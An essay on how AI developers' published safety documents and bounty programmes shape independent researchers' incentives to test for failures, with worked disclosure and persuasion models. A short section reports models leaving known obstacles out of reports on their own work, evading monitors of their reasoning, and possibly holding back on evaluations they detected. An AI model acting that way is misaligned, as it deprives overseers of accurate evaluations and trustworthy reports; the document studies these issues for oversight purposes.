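# How AI developers' published safety information affects independent researchers' incentives to look for failures

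## What developers publish, who tests, and what a tester stands to gain

AI developers publish only some of what they know about the safety of their systems. They release results of pre-launch tests, policies on when they would hold a model back, and accounts of things that went wrong. Outside researchers read this material, and some also test the systems for failures, meaning unsafe or unintended behaviour, including safeguards that do not work as claimed. Testing takes time and money, and testers sometimes have their accounts suspended or receive a letter from a lawyer. What a developer publishes may therefore affect how much testing outside researchers do and which parts of a system they test.

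Suppose a developer launches a model with a system card, the document in which developers report their tests, known failures and safeguards. The card reports reassuring results on biological weapons and cyberattacks but nothing on a third area of risk, political persuasion. A researcher outside the company has a free month. She may take the good results as a sign of a careful developer and work on another project instead (deterrence). She may skip biology and cyber and test persuasion (diversion). Or she may check a claim in the biology section because it is specific enough to test (encouragement). Each reaction is reasonable. Which one she chooses depends on what the card contains and what she would gain from finding a failure.

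### The documents

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines system cards as descriptions of the properties and risk profile of AI systems, and notes that people often call them by the older term "model cards". Model cards date from a 2018 proposal for short, readable notes on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues. The documents have since grown longer. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the assessment of dangerous capabilities starts on page 71, after chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), hallucination, deception and other topics. Google divides its information between a model card and a separate safety and security report, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counts at 14 and 217 pages in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), on the system of that name. Free Systems' *Model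 Cards*, an online index, listed 28 such documents from nine developers in late 2026.

A developer writes its safety framework before any particular model exists, stating which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Some developers also promise in their frameworks to publish certain information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to release the scope of its testing, its evaluations for each "Tracked Category" of risk and its reasons for deploying, though it may present these "redacted or summarized where necessary" to protect intellectual property or safety. A gap in a card can therefore arise because the developer redacted something or because the topic was never a tracked category, and an outsider will often struggle to tell which.

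Risk reports are broader documents in which a developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptable overall, sometimes including models that only its own staff use. For those internal models, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, sort the information worth disclosing into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They intend it for public documents, such as system cards, and for the private periodic reports that new rules in California, New York and the EU require. Regulators therefore receive some information from developers that researchers never see.

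Developers publish incident reports after something has gone wrong. In a 2026 report, OpenAI described exercises run by Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking ability of OpenAI's models. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error gave the models access to it.

Developers, then, normally publish some of their safety information and withhold the rest. They have commercial reasons for this and also a more respectable one, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the transparency-security trade-off. Publishing more makes accountability and collaboration possible, but it can also reveal details, such as a working jailbreak, to people who would exploit them.

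### Assurances, admissions and methods

How a tester can use these documents depends mostly on whether they contain assurances that a risk is low, admissions of known failures, or methods and test data that others could reuse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers two models named Astra and Sol, contains assurances, admissions and descriptions of method. Mowshowitz quotes many of the passages in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI assures readers that Sol does not reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement, roughly the ability to do AI research. It admits to regressions in jailbreak resistance, that both models were more likely than their predecessor to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work, and that Astra got better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. It also names five tests of self-improvement, which differ a lot in what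 an outsider could do with them. In one, the model has to cut the time it takes to train a small language model from scratch to a given accuracy. A university group could probably build something close to that. In another, the model gets code and logs from OpenAI's own failed experiments, which outsiders presumably do not have.

Some assurances also deserve more weight than others. OpenAI's model scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the company's High-level biology tests, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator whose results appear in the same card, found large improvements in capability. Mowshowitz suspects that the model detected that it was being evaluated and held back. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen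 internal safety evaluations*. Low-risk findings based on such tests are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

Some published safety statements contain almost no information. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon states that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which gives a tester nothing to check. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that developers often write that a model "may generate harmful content" without naming an evaluation protocol, an observed failure or the conditions under which safety degrades. This reads as an admission, but it doesn't help a tester decide where to look.

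### Four kinds of tester

| | Who pays | How the tester gets access | Who controls publication | What the tester gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The buyer | As a customer or on trial | The buyer, who rarely has a reason to publish | A better purchase |
| Contracted evaluator | Usually the developer | From the developer, often before release | The developer has to approve | Fees, early access, reputation |
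| Bounty hunter | The developer, for successes within scope | Through the bounty programme | Usually the developer | The reward |
| Independent researcher | An employer, a funder or nobody | An ordinary account, or downloaded weights | The researcher | A publication and what follows from it |

Buyers check a product to decide whether to use it, and their only gain is a better decision. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe organisations that read the limitations in a card to work out where they need extra guardrails or a human check. Economists who model disclosure also tend to assume this kind of reader.

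OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out typical terms for contracted evaluators. OpenAI offers all of them compensation, in money or in free use of its models. Some decline it, and the amount never depends on the result. Where the work calls for it, they also get access that ordinary users lack, to early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. In return they sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Its published contract excerpts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) raises a concern about "picking early winners", because people who do red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail, to learn how it fails) also get a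 head start on everyone else in research or business.

Bounty hunters are paid only if they find a failure that qualifies. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a novel universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of prompts, and gives accepted participants free access to a model to test. Participants may say publicly that they take part, but they may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward for a universal jailbreak on biological questions to $50,000, also under a non-disclosure agreement. In the preceding round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) paid the full reward only to the first person to succeed.

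A bounty's scope matters to testers as much as its payout. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty that invited reports of hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. The bounty excluded jailbreaks, so a tester with a new jailbreak has to wait for one of the private campaigns.

An independent researcher neither works for the developer nor receives payment from it, and decides alone what to test and what to publish. Some testers are hard to classify. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited outside researchers to apply for access to unreleased models, and those who accept may be closer to contracted evaluators, depending on the terms. Gray Swan, a testing startup, says that it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports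 that Gray Swan also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, and that it ranked one of Nvidia's models as the most vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions.

Readers of a published evaluation often cannot tell what kind of tester produced it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered various topics. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which includes how the developer or publisher chose the evaluators and who paid them.

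### When testing is worth it

A line of bookkeeping keeps these incentives apart. Testing is worthwhile when

**p × b > c + L**

Here *p* is the chance of finding a new failure, *b* is the gain from finding it, *c* is the cost of the search, and *L* is the expected penalty from an account ban or a lawsuit (its probability times the damage it would do). The formula is an accounting device, not a published model. It ignores attitudes to risk and includes curiosity or public spirit only if one counts them in *b*.

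The terms take different values for the four kinds of tester. For a bounty hunter with a one-in-a-hundred chance at $50,000, the left side is $500, enough to pay for perhaps a day of a skilled person's time. *L* should be small because the developer has authorised the attempt, but the non-disclosure agreement removes whatever the hunter would have gained from publishing. A contracted evaluator is paid whether or not a failure turns up, so *p* matters mainly for reputation. For a buyer, *b* is the loss avoided by not choosing a bad product.

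An independent researcher depends on publication, bears the full cost of testing and has no contract to cite if the developer objects. Some developers reduce *L* with a safe harbour, a commitment not to sue researchers who test in good faith under stated rules, or not to suspend their accounts. It can be hard for outsiders to tell what a safe harbour covers. For example, the bounty platform HackerOne's 2026 entry for a disclosure programme that Anthropic has since closed marks a general safe harbour as present but leaves the field for an AI-specific one blank. That may mean there was no AI-specific safe harbour, or only that nobody filled in the field.

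Published information can change all four quantities. An assurance lowers *p* for anyone who believes it, but it can raise *b*, because a failure that contradicts a public claim is bigger news. It can also raise *c* and *L* if the claim rests on strong safeguards and on monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. According to the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI restricted the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a small, separately approved group, which raises *c* for everyone else because they have to work against the full safeguards.

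When a developer admits a failure, *p* falls for that failure, because it is no longer new, and rises for similar ones. *b* shrinks if a tester only repeats the known failure, but may grow if the tester proves that a fix does not hold. *c* falls because the tester knows where to start. *L* could fall, because a developer looks bad punishing people for studying a problem it has admitted, or rise, because the developer may enforce its rules more strictly around a known weakness.

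A reusable method mainly reduces *c*. It lowers *p* for anyone who only reruns it on the same model, but raises *p* for someone who extends it to new conditions. It can raise *b* by making results comparable with the developer's, or lower *b* because many others can now do the same. It lowers *L* if it comes with rules for acceptable testing, but raises *L* if the test prompts trigger account bans.

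The reduction in *c* can be large. Ahmad and colleagues describe turning red teamers' prompts into automated tests that OpenAI can rerun quickly and cheaply, and an outsider with the same prompts would also save time and money. But the reduction can also be too small to matter. OpenAI described how it adversarially fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Yet it asked outside assessors to review the method rather than repeat the work, on the grounds that few groups beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise.

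Some made-up numbers show how an assurance plays out for the researcher with the free month. Suppose her prior belief, before she reads the card, is that the model has a serious biological failure with probability 30%, and that she would find it half the time if it exists. Then *p* is 15%. The card reports a clean result from tests that, she thinks, would have caught such a failure 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule her posterior belief in the failure is

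(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.146

and *p* drops to about 7%. For *p × b* to hold up, *b* has to roughly double. That might happen if the developer made its claim loudly and a refutation would make her name. It is less likely if the result sits in a table on page 90. The calculation is also generous to her, because a failure that slipped past the developer's tests is probably harder than average for her to find too.

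The card does not cover persuasion. If she reads nothing into the omission and started from the same 30%, her *p* there is still 15%, so persuasion now looks better than biology even though her view of it has not changed. She may also suspect that the developer ran persuasion tests and disliked the results, which would raise *p*. But she has no claim to refute and no test to borrow, so *b* may be lower and *c* higher. If the developer had released its cyber test set with the card, *c* for cyber might have fallen enough to keep her working on it, even though she no longer expects to find much there.

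## Theory: disclosure to buyers who can check for themselves

When a system card leaves out a topic, readers may suspect that the developer tested it and disliked the results. Economists have studied this suspicion for decades, mostly in markets where sellers know more about a product than buyers do. The theory therefore applies better to a company choosing an AI model than to a researcher who hopes to publish, but it still explains much about how a document changes the value of checking.

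### Why silence should count as bad news

Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, trace the idea that readers should be sceptical of silence to two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom. Economists call the argument unravelling because the sellers with the best products disclose first, then the best of those still silent, and so on.

In a simple example, four sellers have products with a 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% chance of being safe. Each seller knows its own figure and can prove it for free, and buyers pay in proportion to how safe they think a product is. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 60%, so the 90% seller earns more by publishing. The remaining three average 50%, so the 70% seller has a reason to publish too. The last two average 40%, so the 50% seller publishes as well. Buyers can then infer that a seller who hasn't published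 has the 30% product.

The argument depends on several conditions that AI safety meets poorly. One is that publishing has little downside for the seller. If the downside is equivalent to losing 15 percentage points, the 90% and 70% sellers still publish, but the 50% seller stays silent because publishing would gain it only 10 points over the silent average. Buyers then can't tell the two silent sellers apart. For an AI developer, one such downside is the security risk of revealing details.

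Buyers also have to know that the seller has something to disclose. Suppose publishing is free again, but half of the sellers at every safety level never ran the test. An untested product is 60% safe on average, so buyers estimate that a product with no published result is about 53% safe. A seller that knows its product is 50% safe would therefore rather stay silent, because buyers can't distinguish it from sellers with nothing to report. The unexplained gaps in system cards let developers hide poor results in the same way.

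Safety claims also need proof. If a careless developer can publish the same claim as a careful one, for example that red-team results met the launch thresholds, the claim doesn't help readers tell them apart. Readers also have to be sceptical enough. Cao and Sun cite experiments in which people correct too little for selective evidence. In one of their examples, one observation in five is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows only 9s and an opponent shows an equal number of 4s, a reader who averages what she sees gets 6.5, although every number is true.

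### What a check is worth to a buyer

Where unravelling stops short, buyers still have something to find out. How much they would pay for it depends on what they already believe.

Let μ be the buyer's belief that the product is safe, and suppose that she loses 1 if she buys an unsafe product or turns down a safe one. She buys when μ is at least 1/2. Without more information she expects to lose 1 − μ if she buys and μ if she doesn't, and she picks the smaller. A perfect check removes that loss, so it is worth

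**min(μ, 1 − μ)**

to her. The value is highest at μ = 0.5 and falls to zero as she becomes certain either way.

At a prior belief of μ = 0.3, a check is worth 0.3. A document that raises μ to 0.9 lowers that value to 0.1, so a buyer whose check costs 0.2 would have checked before reading it but now doesn't, which is deterrence. A document that raises μ only to 0.5 increases the value to 0.5, so a buyer whose check costs 0.4 would not have checked before but now does, which is encouragement. Both documents contain good news about the product, but the second is less convincing.

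Buyers also differ in how sure they need to be. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, give a general formula for a buyer with threshold *t*, meaning one who buys when μ is at least *t*:

**2 × min((1 − t)μ, t(1 − μ))**

A document can deter some buyers from checking and encourage others. A hospital might want to be 90% sure before it uses a model (*t* = 0.9). A check is then worth 0.06 to the hospital when μ = 0.3 and 0.18 when μ = 0.9. If checking costs 0.15, the document that moves μ from 0.3 to 0.9 leads the hospital to start checking and the buyer with *t* = 1/2 to stop.

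No document can raise the average value of a check, at least when checks are perfect. If a buyer updates correctly, her possible beliefs after reading must average out to her prior. Because min(μ, 1 − μ) is concave, the average value of a check then can't exceed its value at that prior. For example, a document might take her from 0.3 to 0.5 with probability 60% and to 0 with probability 40%. A check is then worth 0.5 × 60% = 0.3 on average, the same as before she read the document. But documents can still change how often people check. In this example, the buyer with a cost of 0.4 goes from never checking to checking 60% of the time.

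By contrast, a weak check that gives the right answer only 60% of the time is worthless at a belief of 0.3, because even a favourable result lifts μ only to 0.39 and she still wouldn't buy. At a belief of 0.5, the same check is worth 0.1. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* traces to Radner and Stiglitz (1984) the general point that a signal has no value if none of its possible results would change the decision. A document that brings readers close to their threshold can therefore make a previously worthless check valuable. This matters for AI because a month of probing by an outsider is usually a weak check. It can turn up a failure, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exist.

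### Choosing the test instead of the result

In the unravelling argument, the seller already has its results and decides whether to show them. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's (2011) model of Bayesian persuasion, the seller instead chooses which test to run before it knows the outcome, and must report the outcome truthfully.

This still leaves the seller a lot of influence. Keep the prior at 0.3 and the buyer's threshold at 1/2. With a test that identifies every unsafe product, the seller makes a sale 30% of the time. It does better with an easier test, one that all safe products pass along with three in seven unsafe ones. A pass then moves the buyer's belief to

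0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

which is just enough for her to buy, and products pass 60% of the time. The seller has doubled its sales without lying, and the buyer has drawn the correct conclusion from the evidence. She gains nothing from the document, though. Before it she would have turned down every product and been wrong 30% of the time. Now she buys after a pass, and half of those products are unsafe, so she is still wrong 30% of the time.

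A developer that commits to its tests in a safety framework before training a model comes fairly close to meeting this assumption. If it drops tests after seeing the results, the unravelling case applies again.

### Documents that leave nothing worth checking

The easy test has a weakness if the buyer can investigate for herself, because it leaves her belief at 0.5, where a check is most useful. Matysková and Montes (2023), in *Bayesian persuasion with costly information acquisition*, added the buyer's option to investigate to the model and found that the seller provides enough information that she chooses not to.

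Matysková (2018), in an earlier paper with the same title, works through a simple case with a seller, a buyer and a threshold of 1/2. The buyer can choose any kind of check, from a quick look to a complete investigation, and pays λ for each unit of uncertainty it is expected to remove (she measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy, a standard formula from information theory). A higher λ means more expensive checking. The buyer purchases without checking once her belief reaches

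e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ))

so the seller designs a test after which she either reaches exactly this belief or learns for certain that the product is unsafe. From a prior of 0.3, the formula gives the following.

| Cost of checking (λ) | Belief after good news | Chance of a sale | Buyer's gain from the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking impossible | 0.50 | 60% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 45% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 34% | 0.26 |
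| Close to zero | Close to 1 | About 30% | About 0.30 |

The buyer doesn't check in any row of the table. But because she could, the seller has to give her a better document to dissuade her from checking. An outsider who counted investigations would find none and might wrongly conclude that the ability to investigate was useless.

The proof relies on the seller's information being free. The seller can put in the document whatever the buyer would have found out by checking. After reading it, the buyer holds a belief at which she would have stopped checking anyway, so she has no reason to check. The seller loses nothing, because the buyer makes the same decisions as before. In the working-paper version, Matysková and Montes (2021) claim only that there is always an equilibrium in which the buyer never checks. Other equilibria can exist too, but if there is only one, the buyer never checks in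 it.

The paper's argument holds only if moving from one belief to another takes the same effort whether the buyer gets there in one step or several, and reading the document must not make later checks easier. The paper notes that this can fail when someone who already has fairly precise beliefs knows better where to look or whom to ask. AI safety documents that describe reusable tests also make later checks easier. A reader might then keep checking past the point where she would otherwise have stopped, and a seller who doesn't want that may do better by publishing less.

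The buyer must also be free to choose how thorough her check is. Matysková's 2018 paper shows that the result fails when she can only buy a check of fixed accuracy at a fixed fee. Suppose her prior probability that the product is safe is 0.1, and the check is right 80% of the time and costs 0.05. To sell without a check, the seller would have to raise her belief to 0.75, which it can do 13.3% of the time. But she is willing to check at a belief of 0.25, which the seller can reach 40% of the time. The check then comes back favourable in 35% of those cases, for total sales of 14%. The seller prefers her to check because the check sometimes clears an unsafe product. At a belief of 0.25, the check's expected benefit to her equals its fee, so she gains nothing. An unreliable outside test can therefore help a seller more than a thorough document of its own.

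### Who gains when checking gets cheaper

In the 2021 model, the seller never gains when checking becomes easier for the buyer, because the seller then has to tell her more to keep her from investigating. When there are two possible states of the world and two actions, such as buying or not buying, easier checking leaves the buyer better off or no worse off, given mild conditions on the seller's preferences.

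When a buyer has more than two options, easier checking can leave her worse off. In an example from Matysková, she can choose a safe option or either of two risky ones, and her prior belief that the second risky option is right is 0.1. If she can't check, the seller tries to get her to take the second risky option, which requires raising that belief to 0.47. If she can check at λ = 1.5, the belief would have to reach 0.59, so the seller persuades her to take the safe option instead, which requires only 0.28. The seller's document is then less informative than when she couldn't check, and her expected payoff falls from about 0.86 to 0.83.

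Matysková and Montes find something similar when the seller thinks the buyer will overreact to news. The seller wants her to respond in the right direction but not too strongly, so it publishes a deliberately vague document. As checking costs fall, the document has to become vaguer still, because a fairly well-informed buyer would go on to find out the rest. Once checking costs fall far enough, the seller reveals everything. A developer that worries about alarming its customers could have the same incentives, though a buyer would lose out only if her checking costs were in the intermediate range.

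### Documents that start a search, or redirect one

Sellers don't always want to stop buyers from checking. *Sparking Curiosity or Tipping the Scales?* (Matveenko and Starkov, 2023) studies a firm that can pay to show consumers genuine evidence about its product. In the opening example, consumers think the product is good with probability 1/3, and favourable evidence raises this to 2/3. A consumer can find out for certain at a cost of 0.1. Her taste for the product, *w*, runs from 0 to 1. A good product is worth *w* to her and a bad one *w* − 1.

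Without the advertisement, consumers with *w* below 0.3 ignore the product, those between 0.3 and 0.85 investigate, and the rest buy straight away. With it, the cut-offs fall to 0.15 and 0.7. Consumers between 0.15 and 0.3 now investigate, and those between 0.7 and 0.85 now buy without investigating. Consumers between 0.3 and 0.7 investigate either way, so advertising to them wastes money. The firm in the example gains most from the consumers who start investigating, because it is confident that they will like what they find. A firm with weaker evidence would rather target people who are nearly ready to buy.

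Matveenko and Starkov also show that what consumers infer from silence can depend on what they expect. If they expect an advertisement whenever the evidence is good, they take its absence as a sign of bad evidence, and in the example their belief should fall to 1/9. This gives a firm with good evidence more reason to advertise, which confirms the expectation. If they expect no advertisement, they learn nothing from silence, and the firm has less reason to pay for one. Both situations can sustain themselves, and of all the equilibria, the one with the least advertising is worst for consumers and best for the firm. By the same logic, readers can infer more from a missing biology section in a system card once they have come to expect that section.

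The terms deterrence, diversion and encouragement come from Cheng's 2023 working paper *Deterrence, Diversion, and Encouragement*. According to Lukyanov and Safaryan, it studies how freely provided information can have each of these effects on costly learning. The buyer's value of a check already accounts for deterrence and encouragement, but diversion can occur only when the buyer has at least two things to check.

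Suppose a buyer wants a model only if it is safe in both biology and political persuasion. She thinks it is safe in biology with probability 0.7 and in persuasion with probability 0.8, and treats the two as independent. The chance that both are safe is 0.56, so she would buy it. Checking biology would save her from a bad purchase 30% of the time and is worth 0.3. Checking persuasion is worth 0.2, so if she has time for only one check, she checks biology. If a document then raises her probability for biology to 0.95, checking biology is worth only 0.05, and she checks persuasion instead, for the same reason as the researcher with the free month.

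This diversion helps her if the biology section is accurate. If the developer wrote it to draw attention away from biology, she misses the more valuable check. Expected information can have a similar effect. *Forecasted Learning* (Lorenzo Vidal and Richter, 2023) finds that people who expect more news later may choose different sources now, sometimes ones that favor their existing view and sometimes ones that oppose it.

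Sellers can also influence how hard it is for buyers to check. In *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025), a firm chooses how hard its product information is to understand and may encourage consumers to learn only part of it. This sustains sales but leads some consumers to make mistakes. A card of several hundred pages with the important result near the end could have the same effect, even if nobody intended it.

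### Less disclosure when checking is cheap

Matysková and Montes let the seller inform buyers for free. Lukyanov and Safaryan drop this assumption, and the effects of cheap checking change considerably.

In the model, the seller wants as many buyers as possible to accept the product. Each buyer can run a perfect check at a cost spread evenly across buyers between 0 and 1/*r*, so a higher *r* means lower checking costs. The seller pays κ times the variance of the beliefs its document produces, so an uninformative document costs nothing and one that sharply separates safe from unsafe products costs a lot. Checks can hurt the seller by overturning a purchase after good news, but they can also help it, because a buyer who would have refused may discover that the product is safe.

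When every buyer has a threshold of 1/2, the seller's response to cheaper checking depends on whether κ is above or below 2. Below 2, the seller discloses the same amount or more, because a stronger document protects its good news from being overturned. At κ = 0.5, for example, buyers' belief after good news is 0.5 as long as *r* is at most 1.5, but 0.63 when *r* reaches 2. Above 2, the seller discloses the same amount or less, since buyers can now find some of the good news themselves and disclosing less saves the seller money.

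Buyers can lose from this. Suppose the prior is 0.1, κ is 2.5, and *r* rises from 1 to 2, which halves the average cost of a check. These values satisfy the conditions of Lukyanov and Safaryan's Proposition 3. For this prior, the proposition requires κ between 2 and 3.6 and, when κ is 2.5, a starting *r* between 0.4 and 1.5.

At *r* = 1, 80% of the time the seller's document shows that the product is certainly unsafe. The other 20% of the time, buyers think the product has a 0.5 probability of being safe, and half of them check. A quarter of all buyers in this case find that it is unsafe and refuse it. The seller's sales are therefore 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, which leaves 0.05 after paying 0.1 for the document.

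At *r* = 2, every buyer who read the same good news would check. Only the safe products would sell, bringing in 0.1, and the document would use up all of that revenue. The seller does better by publishing nothing. Buyers then still put the chance that the product is safe at 0.1, which makes a check worth 0.1 to them. A fifth of them can check for less than that, and one in ten of those finds a safe product and buys it, so the seller makes 0.02.

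The formulas also give the values in between:

| *r* | Seller's document | Buyers who check | Buyers who end up certain | Buyers' expected loss | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves belief to 0 or 0.5 | 10% | 90% | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | Moves belief to 0 or 0.5 | 15% | 95% | 0.0625 | 0.025 |
| 1.8 | None | 18% | 18% | 0.091 | 0.018 |
| 2 | None | 20% | 20% | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The expected loss includes both mistakes and the money spent on checking. Between *r* = 1 and *r* = 2, checks double from 10% to 20%, but the loss rises from 0.075 to 0.09. Average spending on checking falls from 0.025 to 0.01, because only buyers who can check very cheaply do so at *r* = 2. But buyers' mistakes rise from 5% to 8%, which more than cancels the saving.

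Up to *r* = 1.5, the seller keeps publishing the same document and buyers benefit from cheaper checks. Beyond that, the seller quickly publishes less, and from about *r* = 1.76 it publishes nothing. A programme that made outside checks slightly cheaper could therefore look like a success, while a bigger one of the same kind could leave buyers worse informed than before. The number of checks would not reveal this harm, because it rises throughout.

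How far this applies to AI developers depends partly on the cost of disclosure, and it is hard to tell which side of κ = 2 they fall on. Running a new study of biological risk is expensive. Publishing results the company already has takes little staff time, but may carry legal or security risks. Lukyanov and Safaryan contrast their findings with those of a 2026 paper by Yang, whose model has no direct cost of disclosure. In Yang's model, the seller weakly benefits when checking becomes more expensive, and cheaper checking weakly improves buyers' decisions if the possible states are equally likely. A developer also can't respond by withdrawing information that the law requires it to publish, although it might still publish less of what the law doesn't cover.

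The effect of easier checking also depends on the mix of buyers. Proposition 3 covers buyers whose thresholds all lie close to 1/2, and it averages over their checking costs, so it doesn't imply that every buyer loses. If thresholds are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, checks create exactly as many purchases as they prevent. The seller then publishes nothing at any positive disclosure cost, however low checking costs are. For distributions in between, Lukyanov and Safaryan find that lower checking costs can increase disclosure when disclosure costs are low, reduce it when they are intermediate, and increase it again when they are high. In some of these cases the seller publishes less and earns more, because buyers discover enough good news on their own.

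Each buyer in these comparisons also keeps her result to herself, so if a thousand buyers want to know whether the same model is safe, each has to pay for her own check.

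## Theory: what changes when the tester publishes

A buyer benefits from a check only if it changes what she buys, and a good result can do that as well as a bad one. An independent researcher gives her result away. Her reward, such as a publication or a reputation, usually depends on finding a failure that nobody has reported before and that other people care about. If she works carefully for a month and finds no failure, she may have little to show for it.

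### The publisher's payoff

Let μ again be the probability that the system is safe, and let *d* be the chance that the researcher's test finds a failure if there is one. If a finding is worth *b* to her, she expects to gain

**(1 − μ) × d × b**

This is the *p × b* from the earlier bookkeeping formula, with *p* split into its two parts. Like the formula below, it is an illustration, not a result from the literature. When *b* is fixed, the gain falls linearly as μ rises, so any reassurance she believes makes testing less attractive.

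But a surprising failure is bigger news, so *b* may itself rise with μ. Suppose that *b* = *b*₀ + *b*₁μ, where *b*₀ is what any new failure earns and *b*₁μ is the extra for contradicting a belief in safety. The gain is then

**(1 − μ) × d × (b₀ + b₁μ)**

It peaks at μ = (*b*₁ − *b*₀) / (2*b*₁) if *b*₁ is larger than *b*₀; otherwise it only falls as μ rises. With *d* = 0.5, *b*₀ = 2 and *b*₁ = 10, the peak is at μ = 0.4. The table compares this researcher with one whose reward is fixed at 6 and with a buyer who loses 1 from a wrong decision. The last column assumes the buyer uses the researcher's test, which finds half of all failures and never raises a false alarm.

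| Belief in safety (μ) | Publisher, reward fixed at 6 | Publisher, reward 2 + 10μ | Buyer, perfect check | Buyer, same test as the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The publisher's gains and the buyer's are in different units, so only the pattern within each column matters. If testing costs 1.5, including the legal risk, the researcher with the rising reward tests when μ is between about 0.16 and 0.64, so she tests at 0.2 and 0.4 but not at 0.9.

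Publishers and buyers both have little reason to test a system when its document is very convincing. Their incentives differ most when the system has a poor reputation. At μ = 0.2, the researcher's test is too weak to change the buyer's decision, so it is worth nothing to the buyer. The researcher still has a reason to run it, because she wants to find a failure and has a 40% chance of doing so.

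A mildly reassuring document can therefore encourage her to test. At μ = 0.1 she expects to gain 1.35 and doesn't test, but if a document raises μ to 0.4, she does. A document that settles the question stops her whether the news is good or bad. Suppose μ starts at 0.4, and the document moves it to 0.9 with probability 3/8 and to 0.1 with probability 5/8. She would have tested without the document, but she doesn't test after either result, because at 0.9 a failure is too unlikely and at 0.1 it is too unsurprising.

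A document also can't raise her expected gain on average. With a fixed reward, the average stays the same because the formula is linear in μ. With a rising reward, it falls by *d* × *b*₁ times the variance of the beliefs the document produces, from 1.8 to 1.05 in this example.

The analysis so far assumes that the researcher and her audience hold the same belief, which they often won't. She estimates her chance of finding a failure from how safe she thinks the system is, but her reward depends on how safe other people think it is. If she stays at 0.4 while the public moves to 0.9, her expected gain is 0.5 × 0.6 × 11 = 3.3, nearly double the 1.8 she started with. So a confident claim attracts testers most when it convinces the public but not specialists. Detailed evidence that also persuades specialists has the opposite effect, unless the details make the claim easier to test.

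### Why surprise earns more

Journals and conferences have limited space, and readers have limited time. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) considers a simple case where policymakers read published studies to decide whether to adopt a programme, which they don't do by default. If a journal can publish only some studies, the best rule is to publish those with results good enough to change that decision. This rule looks like an ordinary one-sided test for statistical significance, and it produces publication bias even though the journal is trying to help its readers.

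A failure would change decisions about an AI model that people already use, while a clean result would change decisions about one they avoid. An editor who rewarded only results that would change a decision would give no reward for another failure in a distrusted system, and the publisher's incentives would move closer to the buyer's. In practice, editors probably give a vivid failure some reward anyway, which is why *b*₀ is above zero in the example.

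*Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) finds that when researchers must spend their own resources on studies and can manipulate them, the best policy is to publish some unsurprising results as well as surprising ones. This policy also involves knowingly tolerating some biased studies at the margin. The paper credits Frankel and Kasy (2022) with showing that publishing the most surprising results is best if one ignores how researchers respond.

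Rewarding unsurprising results would matter a good deal for AI testing, because the researcher would gain something even when she found no failures. At μ = 0.9, she finds no failures 95% of the time. If a clean result were worth 1 to her, her expected gain would rise from 0.55 to 1.5, just enough to cover her costs. A venue that published careful null results could therefore keep people testing systems that look safe.

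Some models of AI commentary pay for accuracy instead. In Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), *Media and responsible AI governance*, journalists and other commentators recommend for or against an AI system. A commentator whose followers act on the advice gains reputation if it is right and loses reputation if it is wrong. She can pay to investigate and be certain, or guess. From the payoffs in the paper, investigating is worthwhile when

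**cost of investigating < chance that a guess is wrong × (reputation gained if right + reputation lost if wrong)**

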